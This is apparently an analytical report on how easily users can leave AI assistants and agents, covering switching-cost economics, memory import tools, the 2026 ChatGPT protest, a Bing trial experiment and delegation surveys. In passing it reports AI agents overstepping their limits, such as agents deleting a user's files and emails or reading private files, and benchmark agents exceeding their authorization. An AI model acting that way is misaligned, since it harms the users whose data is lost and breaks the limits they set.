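Suppose it costs any provider $100 a year to serve a user, and moving costs the user $60. In the second year a rival can offer its agent for $100, but the user would spend $160 in all to get it, so the current provider can charge just under $160. To win that extra $60, the providers undercut each other in the first year until the price reaches $40. The user pays $200 over the two years, the same as if moving were free.

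Real customers usually do worse than this. A very low opening price may attract people who leave when the offer ends, so firms may spend on advertising instead. Most of the more detailed models that Farrell and Klemperer review predict that switching costs raise profits, and the limited evidence mostly supports this.

Farrell and Klemperer add that a firm can exploit settled customers through low quality as well as high prices. For an agent, low quality could mean less restraint. Suppose that $20 of the provider's $100 goes on keeping the agent within bounds, and that without this spending the user would lose an expected $50 a year to overreach. The provider's profit in the second year is then roughly:

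| Situation in the second year | Provider keeps the agent restrained | Provider stops |
|---|---|---|
| User sees the overreach, provider can set any price | $60 | $30 |
| User sees the overreach, price fixed at $100 | $0 | $20 |
| User can't see the overreach, provider can set any price | $60 | $80 |

In the first case, the provider profits more by restraining the agent and charging for it. An overreaching agent would be worth $50 less to the user, so the provider would have to cut its price to $110 to keep them. In the second case, the provider can't raise its price, so it saves $20 by not restraining the agent. The user loses $50 but stays because leaving would cost $60. In the third case, the provider gains from dropping restraint whether or not leaving is costly, because a user who can't see overreach has no reason to leave.

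Settled users get some protection if the provider also wants new ones. Klemperer notes that a firm with a single price for everyone has to compromise between exploiting old customers and attracting new ones. The same should apply to an agent's restraint, since providers generally sell the same agent to both groups. But the protection is weaker when a firm has many settled customers, because it gains more from exploiting them. It also depends on new customers being able to judge an agent's restraint before they buy.

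### Memory and chat history

In 2026, providers made it easier for users to move an assistant's "memory" of them to a competitor. In early March, Anthropic simplified its tool for importing memory and gave free users a memory feature, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026).

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* describes how users can move their memory from another assistant to Claude. They paste a ready-made request into the old assistant, which replies with a list of what it has stored about them. They then paste that list into Claude, which extracts the main points and saves them as separate entries. Users can export their memory from Claude in much the same way.

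Memories imported into Claude may be incomplete. The old assistant has to list everything it remembers, and Anthropic describes the import feature as experimental. Claude's memory also focuses on work, so it may drop personal details that could matter to someone whose agent arranges school runs and medical appointments.

Google followed on 26 March with a similar memory tool and a way to upload whole chat histories for personal accounts (Sanglaji 2026, *Make the switch*). Users can upload up to five files a day of up to 5 GB each, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Google may use the imported chats to train its models. Someone who leaves a provider over privacy can therefore end up with two companies holding the same conversations, unless they delete the originals.

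Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. The UK kept this right after leaving the EU. The right covers what people typed or uploaded more clearly than what an assistant inferred about them, and it doesn't require a rival to accept the data. The EU's Digital Markets Act also requires continuous access to data, but only from large platforms' designated services.

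When Google launched its import tools, it excluded users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. They had a legal right to take their chats out of another assistant but could not use Google's tools to put them into Gemini.

### Instructions, accounts and habits

Custom instructions are easy to move because they are only text. Google tells new users to paste theirs into Gemini's memory settings. A specialized assistant built in ChatGPT takes a little more work. *I quit ChatGPT*, from Tom's Guide, recommends saving the assistant's instructions as a file and uploading it to Claude as a "skill".

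Automations are harder to move because they depend on how a particular agent runs. OpenAI's *Import to Codex* describes a tool that copies instructions, settings, skills, plugins, projects and recent chats from other agents into OpenAI's programming agent. But OpenAI's *Migrate to Codex* tells users to review the result before relying on it, including restrictions on what the agent may do and "hooks", scripts that run automatically at set points in its work. Someone who leaves an agent because it overstepped therefore has to check that the limits they set for the old agent still work in the new one.

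Users who switch agents generally have to give the new one permission to use their mailbox, calendar and other connected accounts, and a careful user will also cancel the old agent's access. Shared technical standards reduce some of this work. Genasci Smith and colleagues describe the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic launched in 2024 and the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now manages. It gives agents from different companies a common way to connect to outside tools, so a service doesn't need a separate connection for each agent.

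Users can't export their habits, but they may not need to relearn much. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* says there isn't much of a learning curve and that people can use either chatbot without any memory. An agent probably takes longer to learn. People tend to respond to an agent's failures with new instructions and manual checks, and some of what they learn will be specific to that agent.

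### When someone else makes the choice

An employee often can't leave, because the employer holds the contract. Anthropic says members of its Team and Enterprise plans can export their own chats only if an owner of the organization has turned on that setting, and that the export leaves out the contents of uploaded files. Google's import tool doesn't accept work accounts. An employee who objects to an agent's behavior can complain, or avoid the agent where the job allows. The employer can cancel hundreds of subscriptions at once, but it may not know about the overreach its staff see.

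Phones, browsers and office software often come with an agent already installed. A user who leaves it has nothing to move and may only need to change a setting. But an outside agent may not get the same access. Doubao, an assistant built into certain smartphones in China, can complete tasks across any app on the phone if the user permits it. Shahidi and colleagues expect competition to depend partly on whether companies work with rival agents or exclude them. If a phone maker shuts out other agents, a user who wants a more restrained one with the same reach may have to buy another phone.

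### How many assistants people use

Multi-homing is economists' term for regularly using more than one competing provider. It makes leaving easier, because someone who already uses a second assistant has an account with it and knows how it works.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, March 2026) surveyed users of AI chat assistants in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers about which assistants they used, 82.4% had used at least two in the previous six months and 52.9% at least three, with a median of three. The paper concludes that switching costs are negligible because a user can just open another browser tab.

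Participants came mainly from Reddit communities about AI and from professional networks, and about four in five used AI chat daily, so the sample probably overstates how many assistants most people use. People who used an assistant at some point in six months also may not rely on it. In Zou's larger survey of US users, nearly twice as many people had tried a second assistant as relied on different ones for different tasks.

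Awan and colleagues also asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. 43.5% said they would keep their plan, 21.7% would move to a cheaper one, 20.3% would switch to a rival, and 14.5% would give up AI tools. If they did as they said, about a third would leave over a $5 rise on a $20 plan. But people often overstate what they would do in hypothetical cases, and a price rise is much easier to notice than overreach.

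One result suggests stronger ties between users and their assistants. People whose first AI assistant was ChatGPT rated their satisfaction with ChatGPT at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 2.82 for people who started with another assistant. Awan and colleagues think people become attached to the first product they learn. Selection could also explain the gap. Some people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it will have left, and people who started elsewhere may have had different needs to begin with.

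Companies that build products on other companies' models can often switch models more easily than their customers can switch products. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish providers that train their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from those that adapt someone else's, such as Harvey and Sierra. The second kind can replace the model while customers keep the same screens, logins and saved instructions. Qu and colleagues ran the same three models in four coding products, which shows that the parts are fairly interchangeable. A software company unhappy with a model's overreach could therefore punish the model's developer without asking its own users to move. It would still have to repeat its tests, because one of the models Qu and colleagues ran overstepped about 25 times as often in one product as in another.

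### Paying Google users to try Bing

People often stay with a product even when leaving would be easy, and it can be hard to tell why. Farrell and Klemperer cite an estimate that American households behaved as if changing breakfast cereal cost them $3.43, more than the price of any brand. Since a shopper can change cereals by picking up a different box, the estimate must include much more than the effort of switching.

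Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, a study first issued in 2025, used an experiment to separate the reasons people stay with Google. In spring 2024 they recruited US computer users through Prolific and installed a browser extension that recorded their searches. The final sample was 1,461 people, about 96% of whom used Google. Among the Google users:

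- One group chose a default search engine, with step-by-step help to set it.
- Another group received an offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks. At the end they chose a default in the same way as the first group.
- A third group received an offer of $10 to make Bing their default for two days. After that the researchers left them alone.

| Group | Bing's share of searches near the end of the two months |
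|---|---|
| Chose a default | 2.5% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two weeks, then chose | 22% |
| Offered money to use Bing for two days, then left alone | About 40% |

In the first group, switching took almost no effort and everyone had to think about the choice, but only 1.2% moved to Bing, so effort wasn't what kept most people with Google. From the full experiment, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the cost of switching itself is negligible.

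Experience with Bing made a much bigger difference. Of the people who accepted money to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep it when the payments stopped. In a later survey of some of those who stayed, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The experiment can't fully separate learning that Bing is good from forming a new habit. If habit was the main reason people stayed, two weeks was enough to replace a habit that had lasted years.

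Inattention shows up in the third group. Two months later, people who had accepted the two-day offer were doing 46% of their searches on Bing, compared with about 35% among those who had completed the two-week trial and then made a deliberate choice. The true effect of inattention may be larger than this gap, because the two-day offer, which 81% of people accepted, probably drew in more people who firmly preferred Google. When the researchers asked some of those who had stayed with Bing why, 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never reconsider their default.

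Many people prefer Google, though often only slightly. An offer of $1 for two weeks raised Bing's share of searches to 31% during those weeks, and $10 raised it to 64%. But $25 raised it only to 74%, which suggests some people strongly prefer Google. Before the experiment, 61% of Google users had rated it "a lot better" than Bing.

The experiment also suggests that users can notice a service has become worse and still keep using it. For half of those offered $10, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results on each page, so that the least relevant came first. These people noticed, and rated Bing's quality significantly lower than the others did. But the change reduced Bing's share by only 3.4 percentage points. That effect is not statistically significant, though the data are also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

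The results also suggest that better information alone wouldn't persuade many customers to switch to a more restrained agent. Allcott and colleagues estimate that a choice screen on Google's Chrome browser would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points, because most people would choose the engine they already know. Making Bing the default everywhere and letting people choose later would reduce Google's share by 15 points. A provider with a restrained agent might therefore gain more from a free trial than from a good safety ranking.

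Unlike agents, search engines are free, need no passwords to other accounts, and rarely do harm when they return a bad result. The participants also used desktop computers, and Allcott and colleagues warn that switching may be harder on phones. The experiment measured how people choose between two familiar products, so applying its results to agents is an inference.

### Are agents harder to leave than chatbots?

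None of these studies measured how hard it is to leave an agent. It is probably harder than leaving a chatbot, because users have more to set up again. Genasci Smith and colleagues say that agents become more useful with access to more data and context. If so, the people who benefit most from an agent will often have the most accounts to reconnect and the most limits to check.

Trying a second agent may also be riskier than trying a second chatbot. Someone can test a chatbot with a harmless question, but to find out how an agent handles their mailbox, they have to give it access. Both agents can then overreach until the person chooses between them. This inference from how agents work suggests that multi-homing will be less common among people who give agents access to email or payments than it was in Awan and colleagues' survey.

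Setup time could determine whether a user gains by leaving a risky agent. Suppose, for illustration, that moving to agent B takes six hours and that the user's time is worth $60 an hour. The move then costs $360, or $30 a month over a year. In the earlier example, B's restraint saved the user only $15 a month in expected losses. Even if B were just as capable as A, the user would be better off staying with A, which is four times as risky. If import tools cut the move to one hour, the monthly cost would fall to $5 and the user would gain by leaving.

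Coding agents may be the easiest to leave. Their main product is a set of files that the user keeps, and programmers often store instructions for the agent in the project itself. One format for these instructions, AGENTS.md, is a text file that different coding agents can read. The setup is much more scattered for an agent that has managed someone's email, calendar and payments for a year. Agents could eventually handle the switch themselves, which would make leaving easier for everyone, but the user would still have to approve each new connection.

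Making it easier to switch agents, for example with an import tool, would help only the users who think about leaving. About a third of the search users never reconsidered their default. Most users would probably reconsider an agent that deleted their inbox, but an agent that quietly reads a private file doesn't prompt them to. Inattentive users are therefore likely to stay, even if a more restrained agent is free and takes five minutes to set up.

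## When have users left an AI company in protest, and did it last?

A public dispute can make many users reconsider a product at once, even inattentive ones. At the end of February 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had signed an agreement with the US military. They objected to the company's decision, as the product itself had not changed. Anthropic's Claude gained millions of users in the following months and kept most of them, but the protest's effect is hard to see in ChatGPT's own figures.

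### The weekend of 28 February

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract but refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded access for "all lawful purposes", according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). On Friday 27 February, Anthropic lost the contract and President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out its technology. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own deal, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal included the same core limits Anthropic had asked for.

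Some users called this opportunism, because Altman had earlier backed Anthropic's stand. They spread the slogan "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to deleting an account and moving to Claude. A Reddit post with that message drew 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. Besides the contract, people objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a pro-Trump political fund.

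*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), by the app-analytics company Sensor Tower, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% from Friday to Saturday, while Claude's US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store that Saturday, but on Monday it still ranked fifth in Google's store, where ChatGPT ranked second. A later Sensor Tower analysis, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), reported that Claude led in total daily downloads only from 1 to 5 March.

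### What a 295% rise means

A 295% rise means that 3.95 times as many people deleted the app on Saturday as on Friday. Lee doesn't give the number for Friday, so the percentage doesn't show how many users ChatGPT lost. Saturday's total would be 39,500 Americans if 10,000 deleted the app on Friday, and 395,000 if 100,000 did.

The percentage increases in ChatGPT's one-star reviews mean little without the starting number. One-star reviews rose 775% on Saturday, doubled on Sunday, and rose another 480% on Monday to just over 5,000. These figures imply that there were only about 50 of them on Friday and 430 on Saturday.

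A single day's figure also doesn't show how long people stayed angry. From 28 February to 3 March, uninstalls averaged about three times their level over the previous 30 days. Huang found that they peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March, again at about three times the average. Whether the loss was serious or trivial depends on how many people delete the app on an ordinary day. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one US user in 1,000 does. Over sixteen days at three times that rate, ChatGPT would lose an extra 3.2% of its US app users. If the ordinary rate is one in 10,000, the extra loss would be 0.3%.

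Many people who deleted the app may not have left. Deleting an app doesn't close the account or cancel a subscription, and people can still use the website or reinstall the app later. ChatGPT's US daily users fell 13% on that Saturday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week, so much of the fall may have been the usual weekend drop.

Lee estimates that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's. Even if Claude had doubled its mobile audience entirely with people who left ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

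### The months after

ChatGPT was losing market share well before the protest. Its share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Apptopia, another analytics company (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). Over the same year, Google's Gemini rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, helped by a new model and a popular image generator, and Grok rose from 1.6% to 15.2%.

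Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a series of monthly briefs, extends these figures through the protest. The table shows each app's share of daily US users among the seven largest chatbot apps.

| 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | 25% | about 4% |
| March | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

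If the protest had driven large numbers of people away from ChatGPT, ChatGPT's share should have fallen unusually fast in March. It fell 3.3 points, about the same as in February, when the protest had barely begun, and then hardly fell in April. Some people may still have left in protest, since the decline might otherwise have slowed a month earlier. But the 3.3 points are the combined effect of the protest, rival products and everything else that happened that month, so the protest alone is unlikely to have reduced ChatGPT's share by much more than that.

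According to Apptopia's April brief, Claude's daily US users rose 167% in March, and people downloaded it 7.4 million times, nearly three times as often as in February. Claude gained six points of share that month, more than ChatGPT lost. Part of the difference came from Grok, which lost nearly two points.

The protest can't fully explain this, because Claude was already rising. It ranked 124th in Apple's app store on 28 January. Anthropic then ran Super Bowl advertisements mocking OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and Claude entered the top ten, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The number of new paying subscribers rose most steeply between late January and the end of February, according to card data in eMarketer's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. That period includes Anthropic's standoff with the Pentagon but almost none of the reaction to OpenAI's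 deal.

Apptopia's March brief attributes Claude's success largely to a better product and paid install campaigns, "not necessarily consumer support in the face of government scrutiny". But its data ended on 1 March, before Claude's biggest month. The timing of the March surge suggests the dispute mattered a good deal, if only because it introduced Claude to people who had never heard of it.

Most of that gain lasted through the summer. Claude's daily US users peaked in June and were 12.4% below the peak by August, according to Apptopia's September brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). Downloads were 57% below their March high. Claude still had 14.4% of daily users in August, more than three times its February share. Apptopia had by then added Meta AI to the comparison, which lowers every other app's share. Part of Claude's decline reflected a wider drop in US use of chatbot apps, which fell for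 three months in a row that summer.

### Did the people who left come back?

OpenAI could check how many of the people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend later reinstalled it. Outsiders must rely on less direct evidence, most of which suggests people added Claude without giving up ChatGPT.

In May, 65.8% of Claude's US mobile users also used ChatGPT, up from 58.3% in January. But Claude's daily users had grown about twelvefold since the start of the year, so the third who did not use ChatGPT were a far larger group than before. Some had probably left ChatGPT, and others may never have used it. So the overlap doesn't quite support Apptopia's conclusion, in its June brief, that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users.

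Apptopia found in its July brief that ChatGPT users spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT in the 30 days after downloading Claude, so their move away from ChatGPT was only partial. In the three other pairs of apps Apptopia examined, people who tried a new chatbot spent more time with their old one.

Some ChatGPT users stopped paying. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses emailed receipts to follow a panel of Americans who were paying for ChatGPT on 31 December 2025. Six months later, 80.4% of the 40,857 who had paid only for ChatGPT still subscribed to it, compared with 72.5% of the 2,439 who had also paid for Claude. Of those who had paid for both, 24.7% had kept only Claude and 5.0% had kept only ChatGPT.

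About a fifth of ChatGPT's subscribers in the panel left during a half-year that included the protest. YipitData doesn't give a figure for an earlier half-year, so it is impossible to tell how many of them would have left anyway. The difference between the groups is a little more informative, because people who already paid for a substitute left more often, and they could do so without learning or setting up anything new. But they may also have been saving $20 a month on a second subscription, or have preferred Claude from the start.

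Chatbot users also stop and restart for reasons unrelated to politics. Each month, about half of casual users stop using AI apps and about a quarter of lapsed users return, according to Apptopia's May brief. Heavy users almost never quit. Uninstall counts don't distinguish protesters who gave up a tool they used for hours a day from those who used ChatGPT twice a month and might have been about to stop anyway.

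In June, a youth-led group called QuitGPT was still urging people to boycott OpenAI (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). By then, uninstalls had fallen back towards their usual level, according to TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon?*.

### How a share can fall while users rise

In June 2026, Sensor Tower reported that ChatGPT's market share had fallen below half for the first time. Its *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) dates the fall to March, the month after the Pentagon deal. ChatGPT's share was already about 50% in January, so a small decline unrelated to the protest could have taken it below half. By May, ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market, Gemini had 27.7% and Claude had 10.3%.

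In the same period ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users. Its share of users falls whenever the market grows faster than ChatGPT does. For example, if ChatGPT grew from 900 million users in a market of 1.8 billion to 1.1 billion in a market of 2.37 billion, it would gain 200 million users, but its share would fall from 50% to 46.4%. The starting figures are invented, but the final ones are close to Sensor Tower's for May, when ChatGPT had 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini 662 million and Claude 245 million, according to The American Bazaar.

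These shares appear to come from adding up each assistant's users, so a person who uses two assistants is counted twice. If so, ChatGPT's share falls whenever one of its users also starts using Gemini, even if that person uses ChatGPT as much as before. Google makes this easy by building Gemini into Android phones and its other services. Gemini gained far more of the market between January 2025 and May 2026 than Claude did, and it had no part in the Pentagon dispute.

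Shares based on use look very different. The company Graphite estimated that ChatGPT received about 81% of visits to six chatbots in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Both figures can be right if many people have tried a rival but open ChatGPT much more often.

OpenAI's own count of weekly users kept rising too. CTV News reported 900 million in late February, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a "collective 1.2B weekly users" on 29 September, a third more. "Collective" may mean that OpenAI had begun to include services other than ChatGPT, which The Information reported was only just approaching a billion weekly users in late July. Either way, the protest did not shrink OpenAI's worldwide audience.

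The protest may have slowed ChatGPT's growth. The Information reported that ChatGPT was seven months behind its target for reaching a billion users. The loss of American protesters might also not show up in a worldwide total, and the ChatGPT app's daily users in the US were down 12% for the year by June. But the app had already lost US users for four months in a row before the protest began, so competition is a likelier explanation for most of the loss.

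### Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018, newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. Most of them had their data taken because a friend had taken the quiz. The slogan "Delete Facebook" spread within days.

In a Pew Research Center survey of American adults that May and June, 26% of Facebook users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year, and 42% said they had taken a break from it for several weeks or more. The news broke about nine months into that year, so many of these people must have had other reasons.

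The number of daily Facebook users in the US and Canada hardly changed in 2018. The company reported 185 million in each of the first three quarters and 186 million in the fourth. Edison Research's yearly survey found that the share of Americans aged 12 and over who used Facebook fell from 67% in 2017 to 62% in early 2018, before the scandal, and then to 61% in 2019.

So a quarter of users can delete an app without its daily audience falling. Some of them presumably kept using Facebook in a browser or reinstalled the app, and new users replaced others. People who wanted to see their friends' photos had few alternatives, and Facebook owned the most obvious one, Instagram.

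### WhatsApp's privacy notice

In January 2021, WhatsApp, owned by Facebook, told its users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access. Many believed that Facebook would read their messages. WhatsApp replied that the changes mostly concerned messages to businesses and that private chats remained encrypted. It also postponed the deadline to May.

Free rivals were easy to install. Downloads of Signal, an encrypted messaging app run by a non-profit, rose from about 285,000 in one week to 17.8 million in the next, according to estimates at the time. WhatsApp's downloads fell from 12.7 million to 10.6 million.

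WhatsApp users found it much harder to move their conversations than to install another app. *Caught in the Network* (Griggio, Nouwens and Klokmose, 2022) surveyed 1,525 WhatsApp users in Mexico, Spain, South Africa and the UK. Many wanted to move at least some of their chats to another app, but few managed to, largely because their contacts stayed on WhatsApp. WhatsApp had about 2 billion users in 2020 and more than 3 billion by 2025.

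### Which departures lasted

All three protests began with news that reached millions of people at once. Each complaint could be stated in one sentence, though the one about WhatsApp was partly wrong. People responded in the quickest way they could, by deleting an app or downloading another. These reactions faded within weeks, and none of the three companies had fewer users worldwide seven months later, in OpenAI's case, or a few years later, for the other two.

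The lasting effect was mostly the rival's gain. Claude kept several times its old share because new users could use it without anyone they knew joining, and could find it as good as ChatGPT or better. Signal's new users could only message people who had also installed it, and Facebook's critics had no close substitute. A protest seems to work like the paid trial that moved some Google users to Bing. It gets people to try an alternative, and whether they stay depends on how useful it is to them.

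Switching agents is more like switching chatbots than switching messaging apps. An agent takes longer to set up than a chatbot, but users don't need their friends to switch with them.

### How overreach differs

The Pentagon protest shows that some users will leave a product that hasn't harmed them, out of disapproval alone. Leaving was also so easy that even mild resentment could be enough, since both assistants had free versions and Anthropic was making it simpler to import memories.

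Overreach rarely meets the conditions that made this protest possible. The contract was front-page news, whereas users may never learn that an agent has read a private file. OpenAI had signed the deal itself, so nobody could blame the customer, whereas Reddit users blamed the developer when Claude Code deleted his or her files. Anthropic had just publicly refused the same work, so protesters had an obvious alternative, but users who want a more restrained agent have to choose between conflicting rankings.

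Overreach also happens to one user at a time. Summer Yue's deleted emails and William Baude's lost lecture notes made the news, but other users of the same agents still had their files. An incident that affected thousands of customers on one day, such as an update that made an agent forward private documents, would be much closer to the events of February 2026, because it would be public, simple to explain and clearly the provider's fault.

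Protesters who moved from ChatGPT to Claude gave up little usefulness, because the two products were about equally capable. Users who leave an overreaching agent may have to switch to one that is slower, asks more questions or refuses more jobs. Willingness to change apps over a military contract is poor evidence that they would accept that loss of usefulness every day.

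## Do users give up usefulness for restraint?

Restraint can make an agent less useful day to day in two ways. An agent that stays out of the user's bank account can't find a forgotten subscription. One that asks before opening the account can still find it, but has to interrupt the user. Someone who wants to leave an agent working overnight may mind the interruption more than the missed subscription, while someone who sits beside it all day may not mind being asked at all.

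### Do buyers have to choose?

Buyers may not have to give up much capability to get a restrained agent. In the authorization benchmark, completing tasks and overstepping were unrelated across configurations, so a buyer could in principle find an agent that completes many tasks and rarely oversteps. But that result concerns what agents do with access they already have. Users who restrict an agent's access lose some of its usefulness, because it can't answer email, for example, if they disconnect the mailbox.

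Completion rates also leave out the time users spend answering an agent's questions. OpenHands overstepped least in the coding tests because it tended to stop and ask. In the invented example of agents A and B, B's restraint saved its user $15 a month in expected losses. If the user's time is worth $60 an hour, spending 15 minutes a month answering questions cancels that saving. At 20 seconds a question, that is 45 questions a month, or one and a half a day.

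How much an agent's question bothers users depends on when and where the agent asks it. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts about using OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. They distinguish gates, which the user sets once ("nothing sends without a human"), from records, which the user reads afterwards, and requests, which the user has to answer while the agent is working. Users complained about requests when the agent asked about a step they had already approved, or asked on a screen they weren't watching. One wanted to know how to stop a Mac mini from asking permission "to do things I am asking it to do".

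The language model also judged whether the user in each post got what they cared about. It found that 67.7% of users did in posts mainly about whether the agent did the job, compared with 29.4% in posts mainly about the work of supervising it.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try simple tasks on two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents overwhelmed them with messages and presumed trust they hadn't earned. A better-designed agent could probably reduce both problems by remembering approvals and saving its questions for steps that are hard to undo. The Virginia Tech students wanted roughly this, since they minded the unreviewed email far more than anything else the agent did.

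### What people say they would delegate

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults how much of various everyday tasks they would want an AI agent to do. The survey covered 45 uses in nine areas of life, such as travel, personal finance and mental health. Each person rated one randomly chosen use from each area, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The researchers recruited participants through their own networks and then through Prolific between April and July 2026. All participants had used AI, and more than half used language models at least daily.

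Participants answered on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). They chose "none" in 16% of ratings and "the entire amount" in 15%. Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, and mental health the lowest, at 1.51.

Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each of several factors was related to the answer when the others stayed the same:

| Factor | Change in desired automation | 95% interval |
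|---|---|---|
| Trust in the agent to do the task | +0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting AI to lead when working with a person | +0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for the task before | +0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry that life would be less fulfilling | −0.077 | −0.120 to −0.034 |
| Privacy concern | +0.003 | −0.036 to 0.043 |

Each figure is the change for one extra point on a five-point scale, except for prior use, which compares yes with no. Privacy concern made practically no difference. Even at the edge of the interval, going from least to most concerned would lower desired automation by only about 0.14 points (4 × 0.036).

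This doesn't prove that privacy concern has no effect, because the model in effect compares ratings that differ in privacy concern but are alike in trust, expected savings and the other factors. That is the right comparison if some people are simply more trusting, and therefore both worry less and delegate more. But worry about privacy may itself reduce trust. If each extra point of concern lowered trust by 0.3 points, desired automation would fall by about 0.14 points (0.3 × 0.473) per point of concern, and by four times as much over the whole scale. The entire fall would appear in the model's figure for trust, and its figure for privacy could still be close to zero.

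A survey that measures worry and trust at the same time can't show whether worry reduces trust or trust reduces worry. Researchers could find out by telling a randomly chosen group of participants that the agent shares their data, then measuring how much all participants trust the agent and want to delegate to it.

The model also adjusts for the area of life. Mental health had the lowest demand for automation and tied with personal finance for the highest privacy concern, but the adjustment attributes that low demand to the area rather than to privacy concern. Even in the raw averages, though, higher privacy concern didn't always go with lower demand. People wanted slightly more automation in personal finance (2.07) than in creative work (1.93), where they worried much less about privacy.

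The large figure for trust is also less informative than it looks, because saying you trust an agent to complete a task is nearly the same as saying you would let it do so. The privacy questions covered data reaching third parties and AI inferring sensitive information. None covered an agent that goes beyond its instructions, so the survey can't show that people would tolerate one.

Participants often wanted the agent to do much of the work while they made the final decisions, which Wheeler and colleagues call "bounded autonomy". One wanted an agent to arrange an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming" it. Another wanted it to act alone but let them review major changes. In 69% of ratings, people wanted the agent to do part but not all of the task. On average, they trusted a human-AI team (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI alone (3.02).

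Only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or a final say, while 48.0% included a request for the AI to carry out the task or take an action. The 8.8% is probably too low, because the question was about how the AI should do the task and many people may take a final say for granted. But respondents didn't have to approve anything in the survey, and people who like the idea of confirming each appointment might feel differently after doing it many times.

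Participants' median offer for an automated version of a task was $5 a month, and about 30% of offers were zero. Wheeler and colleagues did not ask what people would pay for a more restrained version.

### OpenClaw's users and the warnings

OpenClaw offers evidence of what people do. It runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp, and can reach whatever files and accounts the user connects. It was released in November 2025. By April 2026 it had a claimed user base of more than three million, according to Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026). Ma and colleagues report that more than 370,000 people had starred it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, by August, though a star is closer to a bookmark than to proof of use.

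Regulators and Microsoft warned early about OpenClaw's security risks. On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data protection authority formally warned against using OpenClaw and similar agents, citing risks of data breaches and account takeovers, PPC Land reported. A week later, Microsoft (2026) wrote that OpenClaw was "not appropriate to run on a standard personal or enterprise workstation" and should run on an isolated machine that can access only non-sensitive data. Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, called OpenClaw highly attractive as a productivity assistant but said its built-in security controls were limited, so users should be ready to add their own.

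Few users whose settings are public seem to have given up usefulness for restraint. *AgentWorm* (2026), a security study, examined every OpenClaw settings file it could find on GitHub. These included 36 backups of settings that people had used and 14 files from active installations. None of them turned on the sandbox, which walls the agent off from the rest of the computer, or restricted the commands the agent could run. Most of the backups (29) required a login to the agent's control channel, but only 2 of the 14 active installations did.

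Fifty files from people who publish their settings can't represent three million users. Someone who runs the agent on a separate computer may also see no need for a sandbox, and the file wouldn't show that. *ASTELD* (2026) cites a larger count from late March, when more than 500,000 installations were reportedly reachable from the internet and over 15,000 of them were open to known attacks. It attributes the exposure to faulty configuration and cloud hosting as well as to deliberate choice, so some of these users may not have knowingly traded safety for usefulness.

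The posts Ma and colleagues studied are better evidence of what users wanted. The paper's percentages imply that about a tenth of the posts were mainly about what the agent could access and who controlled that access. Seven in ten were about whether it worked, what it could do by itself or what it cost. Some users kept giving the agent more to use, including one who was arranging a phone number and a debit card for it. Others set limits first. One installed it on a rented Amazon server "to avoid it having access to my files", and another planned to use only locally run models for internal material.

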